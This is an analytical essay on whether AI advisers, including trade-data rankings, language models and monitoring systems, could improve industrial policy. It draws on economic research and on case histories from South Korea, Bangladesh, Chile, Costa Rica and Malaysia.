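# Can AI Advice Improve National Industrial Policy?

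## Industrial policy and the kinds of advice AI can give

Industrial policy is government action meant to change which goods and services an economy produces. Examples include subsidies for chip factories, tariffs on imported steel, industrial parks for garment makers and degree courses that one industry needs. It can apply to tourism, software and farming as well as manufacturing. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, a review of the economic research, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) summarize it as "We promote X but not Y" and note that governments usually leave the second half unsaid.

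Almost every government uses industrial policy. In *Industrial Policy for Development*, a World Bank study, Fernandes and Reed (2026) reviewed the latest national development plans of 183 countries and found that all of them target at least one industry. By the World Bank's count, low-income countries target an average of 13 industries and high-income countries target 5. In upper-middle-income countries, subsidies to business now average 4.2% of GDP, the highest on record, though that figure includes tax breaks and probably overstates the cost.

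Governments also want advice on industrial policy. In March 2025 the World Bank asked 32 of its lead economists, who deal with finance ministries, whether clients had sought help over the previous year with growing particular industries, and 80% said yes. In 1993 the Bank's economists had concluded that promoting specific industries "generally did not work". Fernandes and Reed are more favourable and think other countries can copy the successes more easily than their predecessors believed, but they acknowledge that many of their colleagues remain sceptical.

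The contested part of industrial policy is sector targeting, which means choosing particular industries or products for support. Since 2020, for example, India's production-linked incentive scheme has paid manufacturers in 14 industries, including pharmaceuticals and drones, a percentage of their additional sales of goods they make in India. A government might now turn to AI to choose which industries to support.

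A government can also offer measures open to all firms, such as a road or a tax credit for research, instead of targeting particular ones. In practice the line is blurry, because a road's location favours some firms over others. Juhász and colleagues give the example of a port, which a government can put near the copper mine or near the steel complex. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises governments in its Industrial Policy Handbook that narrow targeting fits strategic goals more closely but takes more screening and administration.

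### Three reasons to intervene

The textbook case for industrial policy rests on spillovers, coordination failures and missing public inputs.

Spillovers are benefits that a firm creates for others without getting paid for them. The first company to export a new product learns, at its own expense, what the product costs to make and whether foreigners want it, and its rivals use what it learned. Firms therefore do too little of the work that creates spillovers, and a subsidy can make up the difference.

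In a coordination failure, making good A is profitable only if someone else makes good B, and vice versa. Nobody invests first, so neither gets made. A government can bring the investors together to commit at the same time, or it can guarantee their investments. If it has judged the situation correctly, it never has to pay out on the guarantee.

Public inputs are things that firms need but no single firm will supply, such as a testing laboratory or engineers with particular training. These needs differ by industry, so a government has to choose which to meet. In Costa Rica, for example, the national institute of technology and the chip maker Intel jointly designed a degree in semiconductor manufacturing.

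### Four ways it goes wrong

Most economists accept these reasons but disagree about whether real governments can act on them. Skeptics point to four causes of failure.

Industrial policy can fail for several reasons. One is lack of knowledge. A planner (any official or body that decides which industries get support) cannot directly see where the spillovers and coordination failures are. Economists struggle too: Fernandes and Reed cite one study that puts scale economies near their highest in rubber and plastics and lowest in petroleum, and another, on Colombia, that finds nearly the opposite. A second reason is capture, where a policy comes to serve the firms or politicians it should discipline. A third is weak administration: a ministry may choose well but lack the staff to run what it chose. The last is failure to withdraw support from industries that never become competitive. In 1972,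 Argentina set up a special regime for manufacturers in Tierra del Fuego that was due to end after 35 years, and it has since extended the regime for some industries to 2038.

Juhász and colleagues have a small model that shows how several of these interact. Take an industry that grows too slowly because of a market failure of size θ, a number between 0 and 1. A subsidy s, also between 0 and 1, closes part of the gap but costs something to run:

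g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

Here g is the industry's growth and A is its underlying productivity. The last term is the cost of running the subsidy, which rises at an increasing rate as the subsidy grows, and φ is higher for less capable governments. The government chooses s to maximise λg + π(s), where λ is the weight it puts on growth and π(s) is the political reward for subsidising.

If a perfect adviser told this government the exact value of θ, the benefit would depend on λ and φ. If λ is close to zero, the government sets the subsidy where the political reward peaks, and θ hardly affects the decision. If φ is very high, even an honest government does best with a tiny subsidy, so knowing θ makes little difference. Better information helps a government that cares about growth and can run a programme. The model has no time dimension, so it cannot show support lasting too long. It also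 assumes the government already knows θ, but planners say they don't.

### Three kinds of AI advice

An AI adviser is a system that gives a planner forecasts, rankings or written recommendations. The label covers some very different machinery.

**Models that rank products from trade data.** These models score and rank products using records of every country's exports by product and year. They start with revealed comparative advantage (RCA), a product's share of a country's exports divided by its share of world exports. Business services make up 2.4% of Guatemala's exports and 1.7% of the world's, which gives an RCA of 1.4, and anything above 1 counts as competitive. To find products a country does not yet export well, the models add relatedness, a measure of how close a new product is to what the country already exports. Senegal exports a lot of raw phosphates, so fertiliser scores well for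 it and electronics assembly does not.

Dividing one percentage by another is hardly AI, but methods that apply machine learning to the same trade records give the planner much the same result, a list of industries. The records limit both approaches. Fernandes and Reed sort the criteria for choosing an industry into its benefits to the rest of the economy, the size of the market, and the country's chances of becoming competitive. Trade data are informative about the market and the country's chances, but they offer rough proxies at best for the benefits. Fernandes and Reed conclude that nobody can rank industries precisely by their spillovers.

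**Language models that write recommendations.** A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that takes in a question, often with documents attached, and answers in ordinary language. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of advice by giving a model a report and asking it to write recommendations for the organisation concerned. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) lists broader uses, including searching more text than a team could read and drafting, which the paper rates as perhaps the models' strongest skill in policy work.

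A language model will also rank industries if asked. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts models to list the top five investment sectors from strongest to weakest, without explanations or caveats. The answer looks a lot like the output of a trade model, but the bare list gives a planner nothing to check, unlike Guatemala's 1.4, which anyone can verify with a calculator.

**Systems that monitor firms or read policy documents.** These systems turn company accounts, subsidy applications, patents, replies to public consultations or policy texts into warnings, risk scores, categories and summaries. Most of them help a government run or check policies it has already chosen, rather than decide which industry to back. *AI and the future of industry* (Labrunie, Fan and Leal-Ayala, 2026) describes models that predict which applicants for support are likely to go bankrupt, a British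 tool that sorts consultation replies into themes, and a platform in the Chinese province of Shandong that tracks industries in real time.

Researchers use the same techniques. Juhász and co-authors trained a classifier to identify industrial policies from descriptions of trade and subsidy measures. It can process thousands of documents, but its output is a count, which will mislead a planner who uses it to measure effort, because a subsidy to a single firm can count as much as China's reorganisation of its whole shipbuilding industry.

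### The advice governments already get

These systems should be compared with the advice governments get today from officials, consultants and lobbyists, since any AI system would fall short of a perfect planner.

Fernandes and Reed describe two ways governments get advice on industrial policy. In the top-down approach, the government picks industries itself, relying on studies by in-house think tanks or consultants. In the bottom-up approach, it asks entrepreneurs what opportunities they see and what obstacles they face. Entrepreneurs often know things ministries don't, but they also have a strong incentive to ask for subsidies and tariffs. Some governments guard against this by separating "my problems", such as a missing laboratory, from "your problems", such as high costs, and promising to fix only the government's own.

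Consultants have had successes. In 1953 an American engineering firm, J.G. White, reported that Taiwan had a future in plastics. By one account, the government's chief economic planner then looked through bank deposits for someone rich enough to build the business, and told him to start. The result was Formosa Plastics, now a conglomerate with investments in the United States. This is weak evidence for consultants' advice in general, since their bad tips are more likely to be forgotten. Lobbying has a more predictable bias, because firms in declining industries have a stronger incentive to ask for help. Fernandes and Reed give the example of Serbia, which in the late 2010s spent almost half of its cash subsidies on covering the losses of railways and other transport businesses.

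An AI adviser with a mediocre record might still help a ministry that hears mostly from loss-making railways, while an accurate one might add nothing if the ministry's officials had already reached the same conclusions. A test that measures only how often the AI was right therefore can't show whether its advice would help a particular ministry.

### What better advice is worth

A simple piece of accounting helps here:

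gain from advice = improvement in the choice × share of decisions that follow the advice × share of the benefit that survives implementation

The improvement in the choice is the extra benefit, on paper, of what the AI recommends over what the government would have picked anyway. The share that follows should include only decisions that the advice changed, because advice adds nothing when an official had already planned to do what it recommends. The share that survives is the share of the benefit that remains after delays, diverted money, badly run programmes and support that goes on too long.

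The numbers in this example are invented. A ministry backs 20 projects a year, each costing 100 million. With its usual advice, it picks projects worth 200 million each on paper. An AI adviser would find projects worth 240 million each, a potential gain of 800 million a year. But because the minister has promises to keep, the advice changes only a quarter of the decisions, which reduces the gain to 200 million. The agency that runs the projects is also short of staff and delivers only 30% of that benefit, so the actual gain is 60 million.

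| Invented case | Improvement on paper (20 projects) | Share that follows | Share that survives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong adviser, weak ministry | 800 million | 25% | 30% | 60 million |
| Modest adviser, capable ministry | 300 million | 80% | 70% | 168 million |
| Bad adviser, capable ministry | −300 million | 80% | 70% | −168 million |

The modest adviser does nearly three times as much good as the strong one because it advises a better ministry. That ministry also suffers most from bad advice, because it acts on the advice it gets.

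The weak ministry loses money on every project, whichever adviser it uses. When only 30% of a project's value survives, even one worth 240 million on paper delivers 72 million for an outlay of 100 million. The ministry would do better to back none, but a ranking of industries will not reveal that. If a monitoring system raised the share of value that survives from 30% to 40% and the ministry kept its old picks, it would gain 400 million, because monitoring improves every project and not just the few where advice changed the ministry's choice.

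Multiplying averages also overstates the gain from AI advice. Advice tends to be worth most when it contradicts the existing plan, which is also when officials resist it. Suppose that for half of the weak ministry's projects, the AI's pick is better by 80 million and officials accept it 10% of the time, while for the other half it is no better and they accept it 40% of the time. The averages are still 40 million and 25%, but the gain falls from 60 million to 24 million.

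Fernandes and Reed cite an estimate that the gains from correcting spillovers across industries lie between 0.59% and 2.06% of GDP. The estimate leaves out coordination failures and public inputs, and it assumes the correction is done well. If perfect advice offered a country all of these gains, applying the weak ministry's hypothetical 25% and 30% would reduce them to between 0.04% and 0.15% of GDP.

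## What industrial policies achieved: causal studies

Advice about which industry to support is useful only if supporting the right industry works. For decades economists tested this by comparing how much help each industry got with how well it did, and the industries that got the most help tended to do worst. Juhász and colleagues cite Krueger and Tuncer's 1982 paper on Turkey and Beason and Weinstein's 1996 paper on Japan as examples. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) describes the Japanese result more mildly, as the absence of a positive link. Many economists concluded from such results that industrial policy was useless or harmful.

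### What the early correlations could not show

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a government that targets well can produce the same pattern as one that gives money to its friends. Some invented numbers illustrate this in the growth model of Juhász and colleagues, where a subsidy s closes part of a market failure θ. Suppose every industry would grow 10% a year without a market failure, and running a subsidy lowers its growth by 5s² percentage points. A government that cares only about growth would then set s equal to θ.

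| Invented case | Market failure θ | Subsidy s | Growth | Growth with no subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest government, healthy industry | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| Honest government, troubled industry | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| Captured government, ordinary industry | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| Captured government, well-connected industry | 0.2 | 0.6 | 7.4% | 8.0% |

An economist who has only the subsidy and growth columns finds that the heavily subsidised industry grew more slowly under both governments. But the honest government's big subsidy raised growth from 4.0% to 5.8%, while the captured government's lowered it from 8.0% to 7.4%. Telling the two cases apart requires the last column, which nobody can observe. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *A few economists are starting to think seriously about industrial policy*, compares concluding that subsidies slow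 growth to blaming hospitals for heart attacks because so many heart attack patients go there. Japan fits the comparison rather well, since it spent heavily on propping up declining industries as well as promoting new ones.

Studies can also overstate a policy's effect if the government backed industries or places that were about to grow quickly anyway. NASA steered its Apollo spending towards places that had specialised in space technology before Sputnik. Gross and Sampat found that the whole long-run effect of US Second World War research contracts on local innovation came from the 5% of places that had been the most inventive in 1930.

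Newer studies try to avoid both problems by examining support that started, stopped or varied for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects, such as a war, a blockade or a rule written in another country.

### Growth, productivity and national gain

Even a clean comparison leaves three questions that people often confuse. The easiest to answer is whether the industry grew. It is also the least informative, because an industry that gets enough cheap money will usually grow.

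It is harder to establish whether productivity rose. Output per worker rises when firms buy more machines, so economists also measure total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all the labour and capital used.

The hardest question is whether the country gained. The benefits have to cover the subsidies, the cost of administering them, and whatever the same workers and capital would have produced elsewhere. Juhász and colleagues give the example of a policy that successfully boosts steel when the market failure is in pharmaceuticals, which they would call effective but inefficient.

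### South Korea's heavy-industry drive

Much of the best evidence comes from South Korea's drive to build up steel, non-ferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals, which President Park Chung-hee announced in January 1973. South Korea had no arms industry and feared an invasion from the North, and in 1969 President Nixon had declared that the United States would no longer give its Asian allies direct military support. Foreign lenders had doubted earlier plans of this sort, and in 1969 the World Bank blocked a steel mill because it judged that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. The government gave the chosen industries cheap loans, lower taxes and exemptions from import duties. The drive ended after Park's assassination in October 1979.

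The policy is well suited to causal study because security fears started it, a killing ended it, and lobbying by heavy industry played little part in the choice of sectors.

Lane compared the targeted manufacturing industries with the rest from 1967 to 1986, using 1972 as the baseline. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the untargeted industries from the change in the targeted ones, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all Korean manufacturing equally. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the drive. Nobody can check that directly, but their output did follow parallel trends before 1973.

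After 1973, the targeted industries' output rose relative to that of other industries by about 130% in Lane's detailed data and about 80% in a coarser series that goes back further. Output per worker was more than 15% higher. Targeted products were also 10 percentage points more likely to reach a revealed comparative advantage (RCA) above 1, the usual threshold for a competitive export. The output gap persisted after the support ended, and the export gains only fully appeared in the 1980s.

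Industries that bought from the targeted ones also benefited. Each extra percentage point of reliance on the targeted industries' products was associated with roughly 4.4% more value added. Firms that sold to the targeted industries gained little.

The evidence on TFP is weaker. In the 1980s, plants in the targeted industries had TFP between 0% and 6% higher than other plants, depending on how Lane calculated it, and in two of the five calculations the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The plant records start only after the drive, so any difference may have had a cause other than the drive.

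Lane did not estimate the drive's cost or its effect on the economy as a whole. Difference-in-differences alone cannot measure that effect, because it subtracts out anything that affects targeted and untargeted industries equally. It would miss the harm if the drive raised taxes or interest rates for every firm in Korea, as well as any benefit that reached everyone. Lane did look for one important harm, a fall in investment in the untargeted industries, and did not find it.

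Kim, Lee and Shin (2021), in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, used records of individual factories to study the targeted industries. The government had built industrial complexes in three of the country's eleven provinces, so they compared targeted industries in those provinces with untargeted industries elsewhere. They also found that output and output per worker grew much faster in the targeted industries, and that the average plant's TFP rose faster. But when they weighted plants by size to calculate TFP for each industry in each region, the targeted industries had not improved relative to the others.

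An invented example with two plants shows how this can happen. One plant has a productivity of 120 and makes 75% of the output, and the other has a productivity of 80 and makes the other 25%. Weighted by output, the industry's productivity is 110. Both plants then improve by 10 points, to 130 and 90, but cheap loans let the weaker plant expand until it makes half of the output, so the industry's productivity is still 110.

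Kim and colleagues think something like this happened in Korea. Between 1968 and 1978, the top tenth of plants in the targeted industries and regions increased their share of value added from 65% to 93%, while the share elsewhere stayed at about 82%. The biggest plants were not always the most productive. The researchers measured misallocation by comparing plants' revenue per unit of labour and capital, which would converge if resources could move freely to their best use. Between 1968 and 1980, the variance of this measure grew by 34% in the targeted group and shrank by 24% in the untargeted group. They calculate that TFP in the targeted group would have been about 40% higher in 1980 if its misallocation had moved in line with the other group's. Plants that had opened during the drive accounted for most of the spread. The researchers suspect the chaebols, Korea's big business groups, which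 used profits from one business to subsidise another and sometimes got special treatment from the government, but they could not test this because they had no data on who owned the plants.

I would not lean too hard on the 40%.

 

Records of plants' capital exist for 1968 but not again until 1978, so the evidence on conditions before the drive comes from a single year. The method also counts every revenue gap between plants as waste, including the gap between an established factory and a new one that has not yet reached full production.

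Choi and Levchenko (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, tried to determine whether Korea's industrial policy left the country better off overall. They collected the contracts for foreign loans that the government had approved and guaranteed for chosen firms. Manufacturers signed 369 of these contracts between 1973 and 1979, for an average of $51 million each in 2015 dollars. After inflation, the borrowers paid about 1% interest, while firms that relied on Korea's informal lenders paid roughly 15% to 25%.

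Most of the money went to firms in the industrial complexes of the south-east. Choi and Levchenko therefore compared the gap between heavy-industry firms and other firms in the targeted regions with the same gap in the rest of the country. Doubling a firm's subsidy added 8.3 percentage points to its sales growth between 1982 and 2009, or about 0.3 points a year. The subsidised firms also had higher TFP but not higher markups, so market power does not explain their growth.

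To extend their firm-level results to the whole country, Choi and Levchenko built a model of the Korean economy. Firms in the model become more productive by producing, but they cannot borrow enough to produce as much as would be worthwhile. The model includes actual Korean firms and the subsidies each received, so it accounts for the sales that subsidised firms took from their rivals and the misallocation that worried Kim and colleagues. They estimate that Korean welfare would have been 3% to 4% lower without the drive. Choi and Levchenko published the study in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2025.

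The estimate depends on the model. Between 60% and 75% of the gain comes from learning by doing, so if firms learned much less than the model implies, the benefit would be much smaller. The gain is also modest compared with Korea's overall growth. The economy grew by an average of 10.3% a year between 1973 and 1979, so a gain of 3% to 4% equals very roughly four months of growth.

The two findings can both be right, because a policy can waste a great deal of capital and still leave a country better off. Kim and colleagues stopped at 1987 and compared the targeted industries with the others, so their estimates leave out any later benefits and any that spread to both groups. In their input-output tables, the targeted industries supplied about 15% of intermediate goods in 1970 and 29% in 1980, so cheaper or better steel would have reached many other firms.

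### Chinese ships, British regions and French cotton

Korea's planners used loans, tax breaks and industrial complexes together, so it is hard to tell which worked. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur's study of Chinese shipbuilding is more useful on that point. China named shipbuilding a strategic industry in its plan for 2006 to 2010 and paid firms to build ships, invest and enter the business. In 2009 it shifted from attracting new shipbuilders to consolidating existing ones.

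According to Juhász and colleagues, China's subsidies for production and investment in shipbuilding worked fairly well, its subsidies for entry were wasteful, and it would probably have done better to direct its support to the more productive firms. A plausible reason the entry subsidies were wasteful is that they matter most to firms that would not otherwise have found it worthwhile to enter. The study relies on a model of the industry rather than a natural experiment, so its conclusions are only as reliable as the model. It also evaluates the efficiency of the subsidies and does not account for military reasons a country might have to value a shipbuilding industry.

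Criscuolo, Martin, Overman and Van Reenen studied investment subsidies for depressed parts of Britain. Officials in Brussels set the criteria for which areas qualified, so the British government could not just pick places it expected to do well. The subsidies created jobs and reduced unemployment. The job gains came entirely from small firms, which suggests that large firms may have taken money for things they would have done anyway. The subsidies had no effect on TFP, so the policy succeeded if its aim was jobs in poor areas but not if its aim was more productive industry.

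A similar programme in Italy raised employment by 17% over six years, according to Cingano and co-authors. Such estimates can be badly wrong if the policy also affects the areas used for comparison, as Japan's Technopolis programme of the 1980s shows. It gave tax advantages to high-tech manufacturers that invested outside the main cities. LaPoint and Sakabe found that investment and employment grew in the chosen areas, but among firms with several plants, the employment response was more than six times larger at their plants elsewhere.

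The French case involved no planner. Between 1806 and 1813, Napoleon's blockade against Britain shielded French cotton spinners from British competition, in some regions much more than in others. Réka Juhász found that the better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity and kept their lead after the blockade ended. France as a whole went from being a net importer of cotton textiles to a net exporter, though the evidence that the blockade caused this is weaker.

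In later work, Juhász and co-authors examined the mills themselves. Many of the first mills had the wrong factory layout and ran very inefficiently. Over time the industry settled on the best layout, and later mills could adopt it without repeating the early errors. This textbook spillover complicates firm-by-firm evaluation, because an inefficient early mill looks like a bad investment even if other mills learned from its mistakes.

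The blockade is good evidence that a young industry can develop under temporary protection, but it is no evidence that a ministry can predict which industry will. Protection also does not always lead to competitiveness. Hanlon found that better-protected North American shipbuilders in the late nineteenth century moved from wooden to metal ships but showed little sign of being able to compete on world markets.

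### How far the favourable evidence goes

Juhász and colleagues think recent studies are clearly more positive about industrial policy than the older correlational studies. In their view, it has typically moved resources in the direction governments wanted, often with large and lasting effects. They also find it odd that economists still argue about whether governments should pursue industrial policy at all, when for schools and hospitals, which also face lobbying and poor information, economists mostly argue about how governments should act.

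Sceptics have several good replies. The evidence covers few cases, and the three Korean studies all examine the same policy. Researchers also tend to study famous episodes, and South Korea is famous because it grew so fast. Smith, who is broadly sympathetic, warns that journals may prefer positive results. As recently as 2017, VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions*, a summary of Lane's Korean research, described the evidence on industrial policy as "anecdotal, mixed, and piecemeal".

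Juhász and colleagues concede a deeper problem with the natural experiments. A study that isolates the accidental part of a policy estimates what happens when a government hands out subsidies at random. That estimate can't settle the debate, because real governments might do worse under pressure from lobbyists or better by choosing industries deliberately. Lane's study partly avoids this problem because Korea did choose its industries deliberately, but the threat of invasion also gave its government unusual reasons to take the policy seriously.

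The evidence is weakest on whether countries gained overall, because most of these studies measure output, jobs or productivity but not costs. Some costs are also easy to miss. In Lashkaripour and Lugovskyy's trade model, a country that expands an industry on its own can lose much of the benefit through worse terms of trade, meaning its exports buy fewer imports.

This evidence refutes the claim that sector targeting never works, and it shows that the older correlations should not have persuaded anyone. But the sceptics are right that it cannot give a success rate, because researchers chose the cases for being interesting. An adviser therefore cannot use it to estimate a typical programme's chances of success.

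### Choosing for another country and another decade

The evidence on steel shows the risk of copying Korea's list of targeted industries. Lane found that in Korea, the buyers of the targeted industries' products expanded and became better exporters. But Blonigen studied steel policies across many countries and found that in developing countries, the industries that used steel exported less successfully. "Support steel" is therefore poor advice unless the adviser knows a good deal about the country, its ministry and how it would deliver the support.

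The Korean case is also a problem for any adviser that relies on what a country already exports. The World Bank's 1969 judgement about steel was reasonable given Korea's existing strengths, and a model that ranked products by their closeness to current exports might well have given the same result. Korean planners relied on Japan's earlier experience instead. This does not show that planners should ignore such rankings, because researchers rarely study governments that ignored them and failed.

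Other data might have helped, though they do not all agree. Liu's measure, distortion centrality, uses data on what industries buy from one another to estimate where market failures do the most damage. Korea's targeted sectors scored highly on it. Kim and colleagues used Korea's 1970 tables of these purchases to calculate a simpler measure, the effect of a productivity gain in one industry on the whole economy, and found that the targeted industries scored slightly below the others. An AI adviser could compute both measures in seconds, but someone would still have to decide which to rely on.

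The studies are more helpful on how to give support than on what to support. In China, Aghion and co-authors found that subsidies and tax holidays raised productivity when they went to more competitive industries, while tariffs and loans did not. The shipbuilding study supports subsidising production and investment rather than the entry of new firms. In southern Italy, Incoronato and Lattanzio found that the effects of a long-running development policy grew after it ended, probably because the chosen areas already had high potential. These findings also come from single countries, but a planner can test them on a small scale before committing to an industry.

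The benefits of industrial policy can take years to appear, which limits what an adviser can learn from the results of its own advice. Korea's export gains were still growing when its industrial drive ended after six years, and France's first mechanised mills were very inefficient. An AI adviser that learned from results after two or three years would have underrated both policies.

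## How countries came to export new products: case histories

Causal studies compare industries after a government has chosen them, so they reveal little about the choice, including who thought of the product, what they knew and what they found out too late. Case histories record those things, but they often rely on accounts from the people who succeeded.

A planner considering an AI adviser can usefully ask what the people in charge did not know at the start, and whether anyone could have told them using the data available at the time. Interviews and documents can answer the first question. We can only infer the answer to the second, because nobody had an AI adviser in 1980.

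### Bangladeshi shirts

In fiscal year 1980/81, Bangladesh earned $3.9 million from exporting clothing and textiles, about 0.5% of its exports. Six years later it earned $300 million from them, or 28% of its exports. *Export Catalysts in Low-Income Countries* (Rhee and Belot, World Bank, 1990) uses interviews to reconstruct how this happened.

The idea of exporting clothes from Bangladesh came largely from Daewoo, a South Korean conglomerate. Rich countries had set quotas on Korean textiles but not on Bangladeshi clothes, so a clothing industry in Bangladesh would give Daewoo a new customer for its fabric. Noorul Quader, a former senior official, signed an agreement with Daewoo and founded Desh Garments in 1979.

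Officials and business people in Bangladesh already knew that low wages and the absence of quotas made clothing a good prospect, but they had no foreign buyers and did not know how to run a factory that could fill a foreign order. Daewoo supplied the training and the buyers. It trained 130 Desh recruits, who had no experience of making clothes, for eight months at its plant in Pusan. Desh agreed to pay Daewoo 3% of its sales for training and supervision and 5% for finding buyers. Daewoo invested no capital, though it sold Desh fabric on short-term credit.

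In 1981–82 the government licensed Desh to import only about 1.5% of the materials it needed, and the factory lay idle, according to The Daily Star's *Desh Garments*. Quader proposed to the governor of the central bank that a local bank promise to pay the fabric supplier in 90 to 120 days, holding the foreign buyer's promise to pay for the finished shirts as security. This is called a back-to-back letter of credit. The government also let exporters import materials duty-free under a system that resembled Korea's. Rhee and Belot think Daewoo's knowledge of the Korean system helped, but they found no documents to prove it.

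Desh ended the agreement in June 1981, and 115 of the 130 trainees eventually left to set up their own garment firms. *Industrial Development Through Tacit Knowledge Seeding* treats Desh as a pioneer that spread its know-how involuntarily, through the workers it lost. By 1985 Bangladesh had more than 700 garment factories. The United States then imposed quotas, and about 500 factories closed that year. After it raised the quotas in 1986, about 300 reopened. *About Garment Industry of Bangladesh*, by the industry's trade association, BGMEA, has since put clothing's share of exports at 83%.

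An adviser with figures on wages, trade and quotas could probably have named clothing as a promising export, but this would have helped little. Daewoo had already spotted the opportunity, and Bangladeshis were frustrated that they could not exploit it. People had to bring the sewing and management skills. But a well-read adviser could have explained letters of credit and duty-free warehouses to a ministry that had never used them, which might have spared Desh its idle months. Today's language models could plausibly give that kind of explanation.

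Forecasting the industry's later path was harder. In 2004 Mlachila and Yang predicted that Bangladesh's clothing exports would drop significantly once the international quota system ended, but exports grew.

### Chilean salmon

Salmon are not native to Chile, but according to *Chilean salmon industry company case*, the country's salmon farmers started from scratch and became the world's second-largest producers in 20 years.

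Nichiro, a Japanese fishing company, became an early investor in Chilean salmon farming in 1979, according to SalmonBusiness' *A murky past*. Coastal countries had claimed the waters within 200 miles of their shores, catches of wild salmon were plunging, and Nichiro wanted its own fish farms. It worked closely with Fundación Chile, a non-profit that the Chilean government and the American company ITT had set up in 1976. Fundación Chile opened its own marine farm in 1980 and did research on breeding.

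Fundación Chile (2012) reports that its managers had to change its statutes before they could create a salmon company, Salmones Antártica, which they later sold to a Japanese buyer. They tested coho salmon in net cages in the southern regions of Chiloé and Aysén, built feed and processing plants, and passed two more companies to private owners. Selling the companies also let the organisation end its support, though nothing shows that its managers planned it for that reason.

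Milton Friedman popularised the idea of Chile as a free-market miracle. *Busting the 'Free-Market' Myth* (2025), a case study from SOAS University of London, instead credits long-term government support for skills and institutions. Chile's salmon industry fits neither account neatly, because a half-public laboratory and a foreign company with a supply problem needed each other.

At the start, nobody knew whether salmon, a foreign fish, would thrive in Chilean water at a cost that buyers would pay. An adviser could have assessed demand from public information about the 200-mile zones and the falling catches. But Chile had no salmon exports, so its trade records couldn't show whether the fish would grow there. The only way to find out was to raise some in cages.

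The farmers later also lacked information about crowding and disease. In 2007 the infectious salmon anaemia virus reached the farms. Production fell by nearly 75% and about 25,000 people lost their jobs, according to FAIRR (2026), an investor network that studies livestock farming. The government then tightened its rules on hygiene and on how many fish a farm could hold. By 2007 a system that monitored crowding and disease on existing farms would probably have been more useful to Chile than any list of promising products.

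### Intel in Costa Rica

Costa Rica's choice of electronics came from CINDE, a private non-profit development agency that business people founded in 1983 with government support and American aid money. *Costa Rica's Development Strategy based on Human Capital and Technology* (Rodríguez-Clare, 2001) draws on interviews with CINDE and Intel staff. By the early 1990s Costa Rica was losing its edge in clothing and other low-skill work to its neighbours, and CINDE was losing its American funding. CINDE's plan for 1993 focused on electronics because Costa Rica had inexpensive engineers and technicians, many people spoke English, and several electronics companies already had plants there.

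A model with data on wages, schooling and trade might well have produced the same conclusion. But CINDE could not have learned from it that Intel was about to choose a site for a new chip assembly and testing plant. CINDE's staff found that out through their growing knowledge of the industry. Costa Rica was not on Intel's long list until CINDE got it added in November 1995. Intel already had three plants in Asia and decided to build elsewhere. It narrowed the list to Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Costa Rica, and announced its choice a year after CINDE's intervention.

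The government offered Intel the same tax break as any qualifying exporter, with no income tax for eight years and half the usual rate for the next four. It also arranged cheaper electricity for heavy industrial users and new technical courses, and the president took a personal interest. Executives at two foreign firms already in the country, Baxter and DSC, gave Intel glowing reports, which a study cited by Rodríguez-Clare describes as decisive.

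Costa Rica also had professional advice. In 1996 CINDE hired the Foreign Investment Advisory Service, part of the World Bank Group, to study the electronics industry. Its consultants recommended small production runs that needed skilled labour, along with call centres and products such as medical devices, and advised against mass-market goods. Intel's plant does not fit that advice well, but later investments fit it better. In 1998 Abbott decided to build a $60 million medical device factory, and Procter & Gamble later chose Costa Rica for a business service centre.

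Intel's investment in Costa Rica was six times what the country had been receiving from all foreign investors in a year (Alfaro 2014, *Foreign Direct Investment*). By the end of 1999 Intel had spent $390 million and employed more than 2,200 people, at average wages about 50% above those in manufacturing. It produced almost 40% of the country's exports. A minister had predicted that about 40 of its suppliers would follow, but only a few came, and most of those were small. Excluding Intel, the economy grew by about 3% a year from 1994 to 2000, roughly as fast as the labour force.

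In 2014 Intel closed its Costa Rican assembly plant and moved the work to Asia. About 1,500 people lost their jobs, though Intel kept about 1,000 engineering and design staff and planned to add 200 (The Tico Times, *Intel to close Costa Rica chip assembly plant, lay off 1,500 workers*, 2014). Intel later returned with a new assembly and test plant, which CINDE (2022) celebrated in August 2022. In 2025 it announced that it would close that plant too and move the work to Malaysia and Vietnam (The Tico Times, *Costa Rica Faces Economic Blow as Intel, Pfizer, and Qorvo Announce Restructuring*, 2025). Anyone who evaluated the policy in 1999, 2014, 2022 and 2025 could have reached a different verdict each time. The engineering jobs that survived the first closure are probably a better measure of what Costa Rica gained than the assembly plants.

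### Malaysia's national car and Penang's electronics

In 1980 Mahathir Mohamad, then Malaysia's trade minister and prime minister from the next year, announced a programme of state-led heavy industry. Its symbol was a national car, the Proton. According to *Industrialisation through State-MNC Partnership* (Athukorala 2014), Mahathir wanted a stronger manufacturing base and a larger share for ethnic Malays in an industry that foreign and ethnic Chinese firms dominated. A state holding company owned 70% of Proton, and the Japanese carmaker Mitsubishi owned 30%.

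The government charged import duties of 80% to 150% on finished cars. It exempted Proton from the 40% duty on imported car kits and later gave civil servants cheap loans to buy national cars. Proton sold well at home as a result, and by 2000 it and a second national carmaker held more than 90% of the domestic market. But throughout the 1990s Proton made fewer than the 200,000 cars a year needed for an efficient plant, and it repeatedly needed public money.

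Proton could reach that scale only by exporting, but its contract with Mitsubishi provided for five years of help with a car for the domestic market. When sales at home collapsed in 1985, Mahathir ordered Proton to start exporting within two years. Mitsubishi promised to consider it but did nothing, presumably because the Proton would have competed with its own cars. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) judged that Malaysia had so far failed to build an internationally competitive car industry.

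Almost all the relevant information was available. In 1974 all of Malaysia's assembly plants made 48,000 cars between them. An adviser who compared that with the output of an efficient car plant would have seen that Proton needed exports, and anyone who read the contract would have seen that Mitsubishi had not promised any. Of all these cases, Proton is the one where a language model with the right documents would most likely have given a correct warning. Mahathir might still have ignored it, because he also had aims that a cost comparison leaves out.

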